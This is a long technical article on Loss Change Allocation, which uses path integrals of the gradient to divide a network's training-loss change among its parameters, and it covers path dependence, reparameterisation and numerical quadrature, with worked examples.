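# Loss Change Allocation: splitting a network's loss decrease among its parameters along the training path

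## Training, loss and the question of which parameters did the work

Loss Change Allocation (LCA) is a method for dividing the decrease in a neural network's loss during training among the network's individual parameters. At each training step, a parameter's share of the change is negative if its movement lowered the loss and positive if its movement raised it. The shares add up to the actual change in loss, apart from a numerical error that extra computation can reduce. Lan, Liu and colleagues (2019) named the method in *LCA* while working at Uber AI, though the integral it uses is older.

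### Parameters, loss and gradients

A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called parameters. Most of them are weights, which scale the signals passing from one unit to the next. The main networks that Lan and colleagues examined range from a three-layer classifier of handwritten digits with 84,060 parameters to a classifier of small colour photographs with about 1.37 million. Both are much smaller than today's language models.

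Training starts from random parameter values and adjusts them to reduce the loss, a single number that measures how wrong the network's outputs are. The usual loss for classifiers is cross-entropy. *Who breaks early, looses* (2023) defines it as minus the logarithm of the probability that the network gives to the correct label, averaged over the training examples. The unit is the nat when the logarithm is natural. If the network gives the correct label a probability of 0.9, the loss on that example is 0.11 nats. At a probability of 0.5 the loss is 0.69 nats, and at 0.1, which is a uniform guess among ten classes, it is 2.30 nats.

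LCA splits the change in the training-set loss, which is the average loss over the whole training set. Lan and colleagues chose the training set over held-out data because they wanted to measure training separately from whether the network memorises or generalises.

The gradient of the loss is a list of slopes, one per parameter. A slope of −0.7 for a weight means that raising the weight by 0.01, with all other parameters fixed, lowers the loss by about 0.007 nats. The full gradient is this list computed over the whole training set.

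### How an optimiser moves the parameters

Gradient descent moves each parameter a small distance against its slope, then computes the slopes again. Computing the full gradient requires a pass over the entire training set at every step. The textbook *Dive into Deep Learning* (2021) describes the standard remedy, mini-batch stochastic gradient descent (SGD), which draws a small random sample of examples, computes the gradient on that sample alone, multiplies it by a small number called the learning rate, and subtracts the result from the parameters. For example, if a weight is 0.50, its mini-batch gradient is 0.20 and the learning rate is 0.1, the weight moves to 0.48.

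The mini-batch gradient is an estimate of the full gradient, and for a single weight it can have the wrong sign. Suppose the full gradient for that weight was −0.05. Then the move from 0.50 to 0.48 raised the training-set loss by about 0.001 nats, even though it lowered the loss on the mini-batch.

Few people use plain SGD. One common addition is momentum, which makes each update depend on earlier gradients as well as the current one. *A Primer on Neural Network Models for Natural Language Processing* (2015) traces it to Polyak in 1964. With a momentum setting of 0.9, the optimiser keeps nine tenths of its running total and adds the newest gradient. If the total was 0.30 and the new gradient is 0.20, the total becomes 0.47, and the weight moves by −0.047 instead of the −0.02 it would move under plain SGD. If the next mini-batch gradient is −0.10, plain SGD would increase the weight, but with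 momentum the weight keeps falling because the total is still positive, at 0.323. In *Introducing LCA*, a plain-language companion to the paper, Zhou, Liu and Lan (2019) put the average age of the gradients behind each update at nine steps for this setting.

*Adam* (Kingma and Ba, 2014) proposed an optimiser that also adjusts the step size for each parameter separately. It keeps a running average of each parameter's gradient and another of the squared gradient, corrects both for having started at zero, and divides the first by the square root of the second. The weight moves by this ratio multiplied by a step-size setting, which has a suggested value of 0.001. On the first step, a gradient of 0.20 gives a ratio of 0.20/0.20, so the weight moves by 0.001. A gradient a thousand times smaller produces practically the same movement. This insensitivity to gradient size matters when interpreting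 how far a weight has travelled, because *Gradient Descent Algorithm Survey* (2025) still counts Adam among the most commonly used adaptive optimisers.

Whatever the optimiser, it visits a sequence of parameter values. Joined by straight segments, they form the training path.

### Curvature

A slope is exact only at the point where one computes it. Suppose the loss is 2w² and its single weight w is 1. The slope there is 4, which gives a predicted drop of 2 if w moves to 0.5. The loss actually drops by 1.5, from 2 to 0.5, because the slope shrinks along the way. If w moves to −1, the predicted drop is 8, but the loss ends at 2, where it began.

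Curvature is the rate at which the slope changes, and here it equals 4 everywhere. With many parameters, describing curvature takes a table of numbers called the Hessian matrix. The entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the slope for parameter i changes as parameter j moves. As MIT OpenCourseWare's *Second Derivatives, Bilinear Maps, and Hessian Matrices* explains, multiplying the Hessian by a small step predicts how the gradient will change over that step. The Hessian for the 84,060-parameter digit classifier has about seven billion entries, so people who need curvature usually compute the product of the Hessian with a chosen direction without building the matrix.

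When the Hessian has nonzero off-diagonal entries, the effect of moving one parameter depends on the values of others. Suppose the loss contains the term −ab, for two weights a and b, so that the slope for a is −b. Raising a by 0.1 has no effect on the loss while b is 0, but lowers it by 0.1 once b is 1. Comparing only the first and last parameter values therefore cannot show how much each parameter contributed to the loss decrease.

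### What a loss curve leaves out

Lan and colleagues trained the digit classifier for 880 steps, making roughly 74 million individual parameter updates, including those of size zero. The loss curve combines these into 880 changes in loss, one per step.

Zhou and colleagues use the example of a step on which the loss falls from 1.85 to 1.84. Every layer may have contributed a little, or one layer may have lowered the loss by 0.03 while another raised it by 0.02. The loss curve would look the same in both cases, and also if one part of the network did all the learning and another part none. Similarly, Wiewel and Yang (2019), in *Localizing Catastrophic Forgetting in Neural Networks*, note that subtracting the starting loss from the final one is fast and simple but describes only the network as a whole.

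The overall loss curve can also obscure when changes happen. Kangaslahti, Rosenfeld and Saphra (2025) argue in *Hidden Breakthroughs in Language Model Training* that abrupt drops in loss happen throughout training, and that averaging hides them. They illustrate this with a loss made of several S-shaped falls, each along its own direction in parameter space and at its own time. The falls add up to a smooth curve with no visible break.

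Tracking the parameters directly recovers some of the missing detail. *Measuring Structured Predictability in Neural Training Dynamics* (2026) computes separate readings for parameters with different roles and at different depths. Across a range of image-classifier runs, one of these readings correlates at 0.978 with the ratio of net displacement to distance travelled. In another run, the reading for the attention layers' query, key and value weights turned upward at about 50,000 steps, near the minimum of the smoothed loss, and peaked at about 75,000, after the loss had begun to rise. The loss curve alone does not show this change in the weights' behaviour. But a reading tied to the shape of the path does not measure how many nats those weights added to or removed from the loss.

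### Why distance and gradient each fail

The parameters that moved furthest are not necessarily the ones that lowered the loss most, and neither are those with the largest gradients. A simple example with four invented parameters shows this, using a step that takes the loss from 1.85 to 1.84.

| Parameter | Movement | Slope of the training-set loss | Slope × movement (nats) |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | +0.30 | 0 | 0 |
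| B | 0 | −0.80 | 0 |
| C | +0.02 | −0.70 | −0.014 |
| D | +0.01 | +0.40 | +0.004 |
| Sum | | | −0.010 |

Ranking parameters by how far they moved can put one that contributed nothing in first place. Lan and colleagues' paper illustrates this with a toy example in which two parameters move across a loss surface that slopes only in the direction of the second, so the second gets all the credit for the decrease in loss. Adam makes the problem worse because, after its first step, every parameter whose gradient is not close to zero has moved by about the same amount, which makes a ranking by distance close to meaningless.

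Distance also depends on an arbitrary choice of scale. Many networks use ReLU units, which pass positive signals through unchanged and block negative ones. Doubling the weights of one layer in such a network and halving those of the next leaves the outputs the same. Lan and colleagues raise this problem with the Fisher information, a measure of sensitivity built from squared gradients, and it applies equally to distance. Rescaling a whole training path this way doubles every movement in the first layer, though the network has learned the same thing. The slopes in that layer halve, so slope times movement stays the same.

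Ranking the parameters by gradient size puts B first, even though it never moved. A gradient describes how the loss would change if the parameter changed. If an experimenter freezes a layer at its random starting values, its parameters may have large gradients for the whole run without lowering the loss at all. The gradient also doesn't show which way a parameter moved. D moved in the direction that raises the loss, which can happen when momentum carries a weight past a minimum or when a mini-batch gives a misleading estimate of the gradient.

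Gradients at the end of training are an even worse record of what happened earlier. In *Continual Learning Through Synaptic Intelligence*, Zenke, Poole and Ganguli (2017) consider a loss shaped like a quadratic bowl. At the bottom, every gradient is zero, and so is the empirical Fisher information, which is computed from the training gradients, so both measures assign every parameter zero importance. Integrating the gradient along the training path does identify the parameters that reduced the loss.

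The last column of the table avoids these faults. It is zero for a parameter that did not move and for one whose movement did not affect the loss. Its sign distinguishes C, whose movement lowered the loss, from D, whose movement raised it. It is in nats, like the loss, because it multiplies a slope in nats per unit of weight by a movement in units of weight. These are the shares that LCA assigns, and they add up to the real change in loss, a property called completeness. On a real step, the loss surface curves, so shares calculated only from the slopes at the starting point do not add up exactly. The invented numbers here ignore this curvature.

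### Where the idea came from

Multiplying gradients by weight changes and summing over training goes back at least to Karnin (1990), who used the method in *A simple procedure for pruning back-propagation trained neural networks* to find connections that a trained network could do without. As Urolagin, Prema and colleagues (2012) explain the derivation in *Multilayer Feed-Forward Artificial Neural Network Integrated with Sensitivity Based Connection Pruning Method*, the goal was to estimate how much the error would rise if one weight were set to zero and all the others kept their final values. Karnin approximated this rise with a rescaled integral along the learning path. Reed and Marks (1999) observe in *Neural Smithing* that every term is available during training, so the method needs no separate phase for calculating sensitivities.

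Zenke and colleagues started from the split of the loss change. They used each parameter's part of the path integral, together with the distance it had moved, to decide which weights a network should hold nearly fixed while learning a new task, so that it would not forget the old ones. In June 2019 Wiewel and Yang used the same integral to measure which parameters raise the loss on an old task once training on a new one begins. In September Lan and colleagues presented a method for studying training in general, which uses the full gradient to compute a share for every parameter at every step. They wrote that, to their knowledge, nobody had used the procedure to investigate network training before. Wiewel and Yang's paper is nearly a counterexample, although it looks only at forgetting. More recently *Understanding the Mechanisms of Fast Hyperparameter Transfer* (2025) summed the same kind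 of linearised loss change over steps and parameters, after smoothing the training path to remove its oscillations.

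## How the path integral splits a loss change among parameters

Multiplying each parameter's slope by its movement and adding the results reproduces the loss change only over steps short enough that the slopes barely vary. Integrating the slopes along the path works for steps of any length. This follows from the chain rule and the fundamental theorem of calculus.

### One integral per parameter

Suppose K parameters move along a smooth path, and let s measure progress along it, from 0 at the start to 1 at the end. Write θᵢ for the value of parameter i, θᵢ′ for the rate at which it changes with s, and gᵢ for its slope, which is entry i of the full gradient. The chain rule gives the rate at which the loss L changes:

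dL/ds = Σᵢ gᵢ θᵢ′

The sum runs over all K parameters and is the dot product of the gradient with the direction of travel. Now integrate both sides from s = 0 to s = 1. On the left, the fundamental theorem of calculus gives the final loss minus the starting loss. The right side becomes the line integral of the full gradient along the path. Since the integral of a sum is the sum of the integrals, it separates into one term per parameter:

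L(end) − L(start) = Σᵢ ∫ gᵢ θᵢ′ ds

Term i is parameter i's share of the loss change. Zenke et al. and Lan et al. both use this decomposition, but Zenke et al. flip the sign so that a positive number means the loss fell.

Each step of a training path is a straight segment, so every parameter moves at a constant rate across it and the integral simplifies:

share of parameter i in one step = movement of i × average of gᵢ along the segment

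The loss 2w² from the discussion of curvature provides an easy check. When w moves from 1 to 0.5, the slope of the loss falls steadily from 4 to 2. The average slope is 3 and the movement is −0.5, so the share is −1.5, which is exactly the change in the loss. If w overshoots to −1.5, the slope runs from 4 to −6 and averages −1. The movement is −2.5, so the share is +2.5, and the loss rises from 2 to 4.5. For a real network, one has to estimate the average slope from a few points on the segment, which leaves a small error.

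Networks with ReLU units have kinks in their loss, where a slope jumps, but isolated kinks do not affect an integral. *A Rigorous Study of Integrated Gradients Method* (Lundstrom, Huang and Razaviyayn, 2022) studies the same kind of integral for a network's inputs and requires only that the slopes exist almost everywhere.

The derivation also holds when L is not the loss the optimiser is minimising, so the shares in Wiewel and Yang's study of forgetting sum to the total change in L too.

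### The table of shares

A run of T steps with K parameters gives a table with T rows and K columns. The largest network that Lan and colleagues list has 1,371,658 parameters and was trained for 5,000 steps, so its table has about 6.9 billion entries. They describe a parameter as "helping" on a step if its entry is negative and "hurting" if its entry is positive.

Adding up a row gives the change in loss over one step. Adding up a column gives one parameter's share over the whole run, and the running total down the column is that parameter's loss curve. The sum of the whole table is the total change in loss. One can also add the columns for all the weights entering a neuron or all the weights in a layer. The entries can be added because they are all in nats, whether the parameter scales a pixel or shifts a neuron's output.

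A layer's total can hide contributions that cancel out, just as the loss curve does. For example, a total of −0.01 nats may combine weights that lowered the loss by 5.01 nats with others that raised it by 5.00 nats.

The table can also be split by class. The full gradient is an average of the examples' gradients, so each entry is a sum of parts from images of the digit 0, images of the digit 1, and so on. Lan and colleagues use this to find the steps on which a layer most reduced the loss on a particular digit.

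Completeness predates all of this work on training. Sun and Sundararajan (2011), in *Axiomatic Attribution for Multilinear Functions*, show why it requires an integral. Their example is a firm whose spending is the product of the quantity it buys, the price and the exchange rate. The quantity rises from 4 to 5, the price from 1 to 12 and the exchange rate from 1 to 1.5, so spending rises from 4 to 90. Multiplying each change by its slope at the final values gives 18, 82.5 and 30, which add up to 130.5 instead of the actual increase of 86. Integrating the slopes along a straight line from the old values to the new ones gives about 8.6, 62.3 and 15.1, which add up to 86.

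Completeness alone is a weak test, because a rule that assigned the whole change to the first parameter and nothing to the others would pass it. Sun and Sundararajan show that path integrals also have properties this rule lacks, such as giving zero to any variable that the function ignores. But every path they allow has these properties, so the properties do not help in choosing between paths.

### The same total, different shares

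The total change in loss depends only on where the path starts and ends. Lan and colleagues point out that the integral in their derivation could therefore follow any path between the two points. A different path would give the same total but could change how much of it is allocated to each parameter.

Suppose the loss is L = 1 − xy, and both parameters start at 0 and end at 1, so the loss falls from 1 to 0. The slope for x is −y and the slope for y is −x. If x moves first, its slope is zero throughout because y is still 0, so the loss doesn't change. Then y moves with a slope of −1 and accounts for the whole decrease. If y moves first, x accounts for the whole decrease instead.

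| Path from (0, 0) to (1, 1) | Share of x | Share of y | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| x first, then y | 0 | −1 | −1 |
| y first, then x | −1 | 0 | −1 |
| Straight line | −1/2 | −1/2 | −1 |
| Along the curve y = x² | −1/3 | −2/3 | −1 |
| y to 2, then x to 1, then y back to 1 | −2 | +1 | −1 |

In the example, the share of x is minus the area under the path when x is on the horizontal axis. Ward, Kamkar and Budzik (2020), in *An exploration of the influence of path choice in game-theoretic attribution algorithms*, derive the general rule from Stokes' theorem, which relates an integral around a closed curve to an integral over the surface inside it. Switching paths moves credit between two parameters by an amount equal to their off-diagonal Hessian entry integrated over the area between the paths. In the example that entry is −1 everywhere, so the credit moved equals the area. If all the off-diagonal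 entries are zero everywhere, the loss is a sum of functions of single parameters, and every path gives the same shares.

In the last row of the table, which is the hardest to interpret, y overshoots and comes back, as parameters do under momentum. It ends up with a positive share, and x has a share twice as large as the entire decrease in loss. A closed loop is a worse case. Each lap around the unit square, from (0, 0) to (1, 0), (1, 1), (0, 1) and back, returns the loss to its starting value but adds +1 to x's share and −1 to y's. Two oscillating parameters can therefore build up large opposite shares without reducing the loss.

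Ward and colleagues conclude that an attribution only makes sense in light of the path behind it. They study explanations of a model's prediction, where the analyst has to invent a path from some reference input to the actual one. The method suits training better because the optimiser did visit a particular sequence of points, which makes the shares less arbitrary.

The optimiser jumps from one set of parameter values to the next, so the path between them is a convention. Using a straight line means assuming that all the parameters moved together. If two parameters x and y move by Δx and Δy and their off-diagonal Hessian entry is a constant m, assuming instead that x moved first would shift m·Δx·Δy/2 from x's share of the loss change to y's. Halving both movements cuts this shift to a quarter, so for small steps the choice of path matters little for any one pair. But each parameter in a large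 network belongs to many thousands of pairs, and the shifts could add up.

### An exact case: gradient flow on a quadratic

Zenke and colleagues calculate the shares exactly for a bowl-shaped quadratic loss. They assume gradient flow, which is gradient descent on the full gradient with infinitely small steps. Each parameter then moves against its slope at a speed proportional to the slope's size, so slope times movement is never positive and no parameter's share ever adds to the loss. The positive shares in real training come from finite steps, momentum and mini-batch noise.

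The formula uses the eigenvectors of the Hessian, which are perpendicular directions with the property that moving along one of them changes only the slope in that direction. The eigenvalue λₘ is the curvature along direction m. Let dₘ be the distance from the minimum to the starting point along that direction, and uᵢₘ the entry for parameter i in the corresponding unit vector. Under gradient flow, the distance along direction m shrinks exponentially at a rate proportional to λₘ. Squaring parameter i's speed and integrating over time gives the amount by which it lowers the loss:

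reduction due to parameter i = Σₘ Σₙ (uᵢₘ dₘ)(uᵢₙ dₙ) · λₘλₙ / (λₘ + λₙ)

These are the diagonal entries of a matrix that Zenke and colleagues call Q. The learning rate drops out because it affects how fast the parameters follow the path but not the path itself.

Consider a loss with two parameters a and b, L = a² + ab + b². Its Hessian is [[2, 1], [1, 2]] and its minimum is at (0, 0). Training starts at a = 1 and b = 0, where the loss is 1. The eigenvalues are 3, along the direction in which a and b increase together, and 1, along the direction in which one increases as the other decreases. For a, the products uᵢₘdₘ are ½ and ½. For b they are ½ and −½. The factors λₘλₙ/(λₘ + λₙ) are 1.5 and 0.5 for the two eigenvalues paired with themselves, and 0.75 for each of the two mixed pairs. So:

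- a lowers the loss by (1.5 + 0.5 + 0.75 + 0.75)/4 = 0.875
- b lowers the loss by (1.5 + 0.5 − 0.75 − 0.75)/4 = 0.125

In LCA's sign convention the shares are −0.875 and −0.125, and they add up to the full drop of 1.

The parameter b lowers the loss even though it starts and ends at 0. The best value of b for any given a is −a/2, so while a is large, the loss is lower with b below zero. b falls to about −0.19, then returns to 0 as a shrinks and the best value moves back to zero. The fall lowers the loss by 0.111, and the return lowers it by another 0.014. Both movements lower the loss because the slope for b changes sign between them.

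A straight path from (1, 0) to (0, 0) would give b a share of zero. Lundstrom and colleagues note that this holds for any variable with no net change along a straight path, because each share has the variable's net change as a factor. Paths that double back still satisfy completeness, meaning the shares add up to the total change, but they can give a nonzero share to a variable with no net change.

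When the Hessian is diagonal, the formula reduces to half the curvature times the squared starting distance from the minimum. Zenke and colleagues omit the half in this special case, apparently by mistake. For the loss 2w² starting from w = 1, the formula without the half would credit the weight with a reduction of 4, but the loss falls by only 2. Their general formula gives the correct value.

The seven-to-one split between a and b comes from the starting point. Starting at (0, 1) would reverse it. Zenke and colleagues show that averaging Q over random starting points with equal spread in every direction gives a result proportional to the Hessian, whose two diagonal entries are equal here. A parameter's share therefore describes one run, and a different initialisation of the same network could change it.

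### What a straight line or a frozen parameter would show

Some researchers use the straight line deliberately. Feng, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *Restoring without Forgetting*, train one network to reproduce its input image and another to remove a defect such as haze. They then integrate the gradient along the line between the two sets of parameters, using 50 points, and rank the networks' filters (small blocks of weights) by the total size of their integrals, ignoring sign. In a dehazing network, resetting the 0.1% of filters ranked highest lowered image quality by 4.4 decibels, against 0.6 for the same number of random filters. So the straight-line split can locate the weights that separate two networks. It cannot show what happened in training, since a weight like b, which moved and returned, contributes nothing to the difference between the endpoints. (Integrated Gradients, the best-known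 method for attributing a network's output to its inputs, also uses a straight line.)

One could argue that b deserves no credit, because a could have brought the loss to 0 alone. *ROOTS* (Jin, Chang and colleagues, 2026) defines the contribution of a group of parameters as the largest decrease in loss available when the group can move along with the rest, minus the largest decrease available when the group stays fixed. It uses these contributions to decide which layers of a growing network to widen. It approximates the curvature to save computation, but the quadratic example is simple enough to apply the definition exactly. With b fixed at 0, a can still bring the loss to 0, so the contribution of b is zero. With a fixed at 1, b can lower the loss only from 1 to 0.75, so the contribution of a is 1 − 0.25 = 0.75. The contributions add up to 0.75 while the loss falls by 1, so the definition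 lacks completeness, but it does measure how much smaller the best possible decrease would be if a parameter could not move.

Freezing b would even have made the later part of the run faster. With the learning rate scaled so that each parameter's speed equals its slope, the run with both parameters moving has the lower loss until time 0.55, when b turns around. At time 1 its loss is 0.036, compared with 0.018 when b is frozen. Every movement of b lowered the loss at the time, yet the run would have finished sooner without them. In LCA, a parameter helps if its movement lowers the loss along the path the optimiser took, which does not imply that removing the parameter would have made training worse.

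### Changing the coordinates

Lan and colleagues argue that LCA depends less on the network's parameterisation than the Fisher information does. Their example is the pair of rescaled ReLU layers from the discussion of distance.

For a given path, rescaling a parameter doesn't change its share of the loss change, because multiplying a coordinate by any factor c leaves slope times movement unchanged. Sun and Sundararajan call this property Scale Invariance. A Fisher entry, by contrast, is an average of squared slopes, so the same rescaling divides it by c². If two layers each have a Fisher total of 1, doubling the first layer's weights and halving the second's changes the totals to 0.25 and 4. *Fisher-Geometric Sharpness and the Implicit Bias of SGD toward Flat Minima* (2026) reports a milder version of this problem for a sharpness score that divides out much of the scale. When computed from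 the diagonal of the empirical Fisher information, the score still shifted after a rescaling that preserved the network's outputs.

The comparison is a little unfair to the Fisher information, because LCA includes the parameters' movement and people often use Fisher entries without it. Kristiadi, Dangel and Hennig (2023), in *The Geometry of Neural Nets' Parameter Spaces Under Reparametrization*, explain how each kind of quantity transforms when the coordinates change. A gradient combined with a movement gives the same number in any coordinates, and so does a table of curvature-like quantities, such as the Fisher information, combined with two movements. For a simple rescaling, a Fisher entry multiplied by the squared movement of its parameter is as stable as an LCA share.

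A larger qualification is that the training path itself depends on how the parameters are scaled. Kim (2026), in *Same Function, Different Trajectory*, proves that this is true for gradient descent, the Adam variant AdamW and other standard optimisers when the learning rate stays the same. In one experiment, Kim rescaled pairs of weight matrices in a partly trained language model with 123.8 million parameters, keeping its outputs the same. The loss on held-out text was almost unchanged when training resumed, but by the end the model's perplexity (the exponential of its loss) was 3.78 higher than that of an unmodified copy. *Symmetry in Neural Network Parameter Spaces* (2025), a survey, notes that gradient descent on ReLU networks tends to perform poorly when a neuron's incoming and outgoing weights have very different scales.

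The shares can change a lot as a result. Kim uses the loss (vw)²/2, where the two weights v and w act only through their product. If gradient flow starts at v = w = 1, each weight gets a share of −0.25 as the loss falls from 0.5 to 0. If it starts at v = 2 and w = 0.5, the product is still 1 and the loss falls by the same amount. But the initial slope is 0.5 for v and 2 for w, so w moves much faster and each unit of its movement reduces the loss more. Over the run, v gets a share of −0.016 and w a share of −0.484, or about 3% and 97% of the decrease, even though both starting points compute the same function.

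Rescaling the learning rates too can undo this. Plain gradient descent follows the equivalent path if a coordinate multiplied by c has its learning rate multiplied by c². Kim shows that AdamW needs a factor of c instead, along with changes to its weight decay and the small constant in its denominator. Without such adjustments, a comparison of two layers' shares partly reflects their initial scales.

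Rotating the coordinates changes the shares even when the path stays the same. In the quadratic example, the coordinates along the Hessian's two eigenvectors are p = (a + b)/√2 and q = (a − b)/√2, and the loss in these coordinates is (3p² + q²)/2. Gradient flow follows the same path and the loss still falls by 1, but the shares are −0.75 and −0.25 instead of −0.875 and −0.125. These shares depend only on the path's endpoints, because the Hessian has no off-diagonal entries in these coordinates. The ordinary weights are only one choice of axes, and Kangaslahti and colleagues split the loss along Hessian eigenvectors instead.

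Optimisers such as Adam adjust the step for each ordinary weight separately, which is some reason to prefer those weights as coordinates. But layer totals are a safer basis for conclusions than single weights. If a change of coordinates mixes parameters only within a layer, the layer's share of the loss change along a given path stays the same, by the rule Kristiadi and colleagues give for combining a gradient with a movement. The share can change if parameters from different layers are mixed.

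## Numerical integration across each optimiser step

A quadrature rule estimates each parameter's average slope along a step from the slopes at a few points. In Lan and colleagues' training runs, the rule that takes the least computation overstated the total fall in loss by between 75% and 4,250%, while Simpson's rule was off by at most 0.27%.

### The rules

Each rule evaluates the gradient at fixed points along the segment and averages the results with fixed weights. Except for the first row, the weights and error orders below follow from UCLA's *Newton–Cotes quadrature*.

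| Rule | Where it takes the gradient | Weights | Error in one step is proportional to | New full gradients per step |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | start | 1 | length² | 1 |
| Trapezoid | start, end | 1/2, 1/2 | length³ | 1 |
| Midpoint | middle | 1 | length³ | 1 |
| Simpson | start, middle, end | 1/6, 4/6, 1/6 | length⁵ | 2 |
| Simpson on two halves | start, quarter, middle, three-quarters, end | 1/12, 4/12, 2/12, 4/12, 1/12 | length⁵ | 4 |
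| Boole | the same five points | 7/90, 32/90, 12/90, 32/90, 7/90 | length⁷ | 4 |

Halving the length of a step cuts the error of Simpson's rule on that step by a factor of 32. But covering the same path then takes twice as many steps, so the total error falls by a factor of 16, or 2⁴, which makes Simpson's rule a fourth-order method.

Over a whole run, the trapezoid rule needs only one more gradient than the first-order approximation, because the gradient at the end of each step is also the gradient at the start of the next. There is therefore little reason to use the first-order approximation when the full gradient is available at every step, although *Understanding Learning Dynamics for Neural Machine Translation* (2020) used it to apply LCA to translation models.

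Simpson's rule is a weighted average of the midpoint and trapezoid rules, with two parts midpoint to one part trapezoid. LibreTexts shows with a Taylor series that the main error of the trapezoid rule is twice that of the midpoint rule and has the opposite sign, so these weights cancel the two errors. NTNU's *Numerical integration* also lists two-point Gauss–Legendre, which is exact for the same polynomials as Simpson's rule and uses one fewer point. However, both of its points lie inside the segment, so it needs two new gradients per step, the same number as Simpson's rule.

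Lan and colleagues call their rule fourth-order Runge–Kutta (RK4), a method for solving differential equations. RK4 evaluates a rate of change once at the start of an interval, twice at the midpoint and once at the end, with weights of 1/6, 2/6, 2/6 and 1/6. It evaluates the midpoint twice because the rate usually depends on the unknown quantity, and each evaluation uses a different guess of that quantity. In LCA the unknown quantity is the share of the loss change accumulated so far. The slope of the loss doesn't depend on this share. It depends on the network's parameters, which are already known at every point along the segment. The two midpoint evaluations are therefore identical, and RK4 becomes Simpson's rule, with weights of 1/6, 4/6 and 1/6.

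### One step, three losses

Suppose a single weight θ moves from 1 to −0.5. The table compares the rules' estimates of the change in loss for three loss functions. The third, max(0, θ), has a kink at zero, like a ReLU unit.

| | θ⁴ | θ⁶ | max(0, θ) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First-order | −6 | −9 | −1.5 |
| Trapezoid | −2.625 | −4.359 | −0.75 |
| Midpoint | −0.094 | −0.009 | −1.5 |
| Simpson | −0.9375 | −1.459 | −1.25 |
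| Simpson on two halves | −0.9375 | −1.014 | −0.875 |
| Boole | −0.9375 | −0.984 | −0.85 |
| True change | −0.9375 | −0.984 | −1 |

Suppose the loss is θ⁴ and a step moves θ from 1 to −0.5. The slope, 4θ³, is 4 at the start, 0.0625 at the midpoint and −0.5 at the end. The first-order approximation multiplies the starting slope by the movement of −1.5 and gives a loss change of −6, even though the loss started at 1 and cannot fall below 0. Simpson's rule gives an average slope of (4 + 4 × 0.0625 − 0.5)/6 = 0.625, and multiplying this by −1.5 gives the true change, −0.9375. Simpson's rule is exact whenever the loss along the step is a polynomial of degree four or less, because the slope is then a polynomial of degree three or less.

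For the loss θ⁶, Simpson's rule overshoots by 0.475. Splitting the segment in half reduces the error to 0.030, a sixteenth as much, and Boole's rule is exact.

In the ReLU column, however, Boole's rule does slightly worse than Simpson's rule applied to each half, though both use the same five gradients. The error formulas in UCLA's notes assume that the slope has four continuous derivatives for Simpson's rule and six for Boole's, but here the slope jumps from 1 to 0 two thirds of the way along. With such a jump, the largest possible error of each rule shrinks only in proportion to the spacing between points. Numerical Recipes' *Integration of Functions* warns more generally that a higher-order rule is not always more accurate.

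Lan and colleagues' networks all use ReLU units, so their losses have many kinks. But each kink comes from one unit switching on or off for one training example, and the training-set loss averages over tens of thousands of examples. The kinks in this average are tiny and scattered along the segment, which probably explains why Simpson's rule still works so well on these networks.

### Why the first-order approximation fails in training

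A loss of λθ²/2 has curvature λ everywhere. Its slope is λθ, so gradient descent with learning rate η moves the weight by −ηλθ. Then:

first-order estimate = −ηλ²θ²

actual change = −ηλ²θ² (1 − ηλ/2)

The first-order approximation overstates the decrease by a factor of 1/(1 − ηλ/2). This factor is 1.05 when ηλ is 0.1, 2 when ηλ is 1 and the step lands exactly on the minimum, and 20 when ηλ is 1.9. When ηλ is 2, the weight moves to a point equally far from the minimum on the other side, so the loss does not change and the factor is infinite. Beyond 2, the loss rises while the first-order approximation still predicts a decrease.

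These errors also accumulate. With the loss 2w² and a learning rate of 0.5, ηλ is 2 and a weight that starts at 1 alternates between 1 and −1. The first-order approximation gives a drop of 8 on every step, or 800 after 100 steps, while the loss stays at 2. The trapezoid rule averages the slopes 4 and −4, which gives the correct change of zero.

On a quadratic loss, any ηλ above 2 makes the weights oscillate more and more widely until they diverge. Cohen, Kaur and colleagues (2021) found in *Gradient Descent on Neural Networks Typically Occurs at the Edge of Stability* that gradient descent on the full training set nevertheless goes straight to this limit. They tracked the sharpness, the largest eigenvalue of the Hessian, which tends to rise during training until it reaches 2/η and then hovers at or just above that value. The loss goes up and down from step to step but keeps falling over longer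 periods. They call this regime the edge of stability.

Lowering the learning rate keeps the sharpness below the limit only temporarily. When Cohen and colleagues cut the rate from 2/200 to 2/300 partway through a run, the sharpness began rising at once and stopped only near the new limit. Avoiding the limit altogether can require an impractically small learning rate. In one image classifier trained with a close approximation to gradient flow, the sharpness rose from 6.3 to a peak of 2,227.6, so staying below the limit throughout would have required a learning rate under 0.0009. Training with momentum also has a limit, but at a different value. For the standard form of momentum set to 0.9, it is 3.8/η.

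The sharpness describes only the steepest direction, and an update usually points partly elsewhere. For a whole network, the overstatement formula holds approximately if one replaces λ with the curvature along the update. Kalra, Gagnon-Audet and colleagues call this the directional sharpness in *A Scalable Measure of Loss Landscape Curvature for Analyzing the Training Dynamics* (2026). Under gradient descent, it is an average of the Hessian's eigenvalues, weighted by the square of the gradient's component along each eigenvector, so it can't exceed the largest eigenvalue. In small image classifiers, the directional sharpness rose to about 2/η and oscillated around that value. In GPT-style language models trained with AdamW, it also rose and levelled off, but below the corresponding threshold.

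*Momentum Further Constrains Sharpness at the Edge of Stochastic Stability* (2026) points out that the sharpness of the training-set loss can mislead when training uses mini-batches, because each mini-batch has its own loss surface. *SGD at the Edge of Stability* (2026) predicts that the quantity approaching 2/η is the curvature along the mini-batch gradient. With 2/η set to 200 and batches of 100 examples, it measured this curvature at about 183. In the same experiment, the sharpness of the training-set loss was about 200, only slightly below the 208 measured under full gradient descent.

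LCA depends on the shape of the training-set loss along a mini-batch update. Mutschler and Zell (2021), in *Empirically explaining SGD from a line search perspective*, measured this shape for a ResNet-20 image classifier. They used only 8% of the CIFAR-10 photographs to limit the computation, which was equivalent to 1.67 million passes over the data. For each of 10,000 updates, they computed the loss at 167 points along the line of the update, and on nearly every line the loss was close to a parabola that curves upwards. A learning rate of 0.05 would have taken SGD close to the bottom of the parabola, but the rate that trained best was 0.1, which overshot the bottom by a wide margin. On an exact parabola, a step twice as long as the distance to the bottom returns the loss to its starting value, where the first-order factor becomes infinite.

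*A Walk with SGD* (2018) had found the same kind of shape by measuring the loss at ten points between consecutive parameter values. The loss often had a minimum between the two values, as if SGD were bouncing between the walls of a valley.

### Separating the oscillation from the progress

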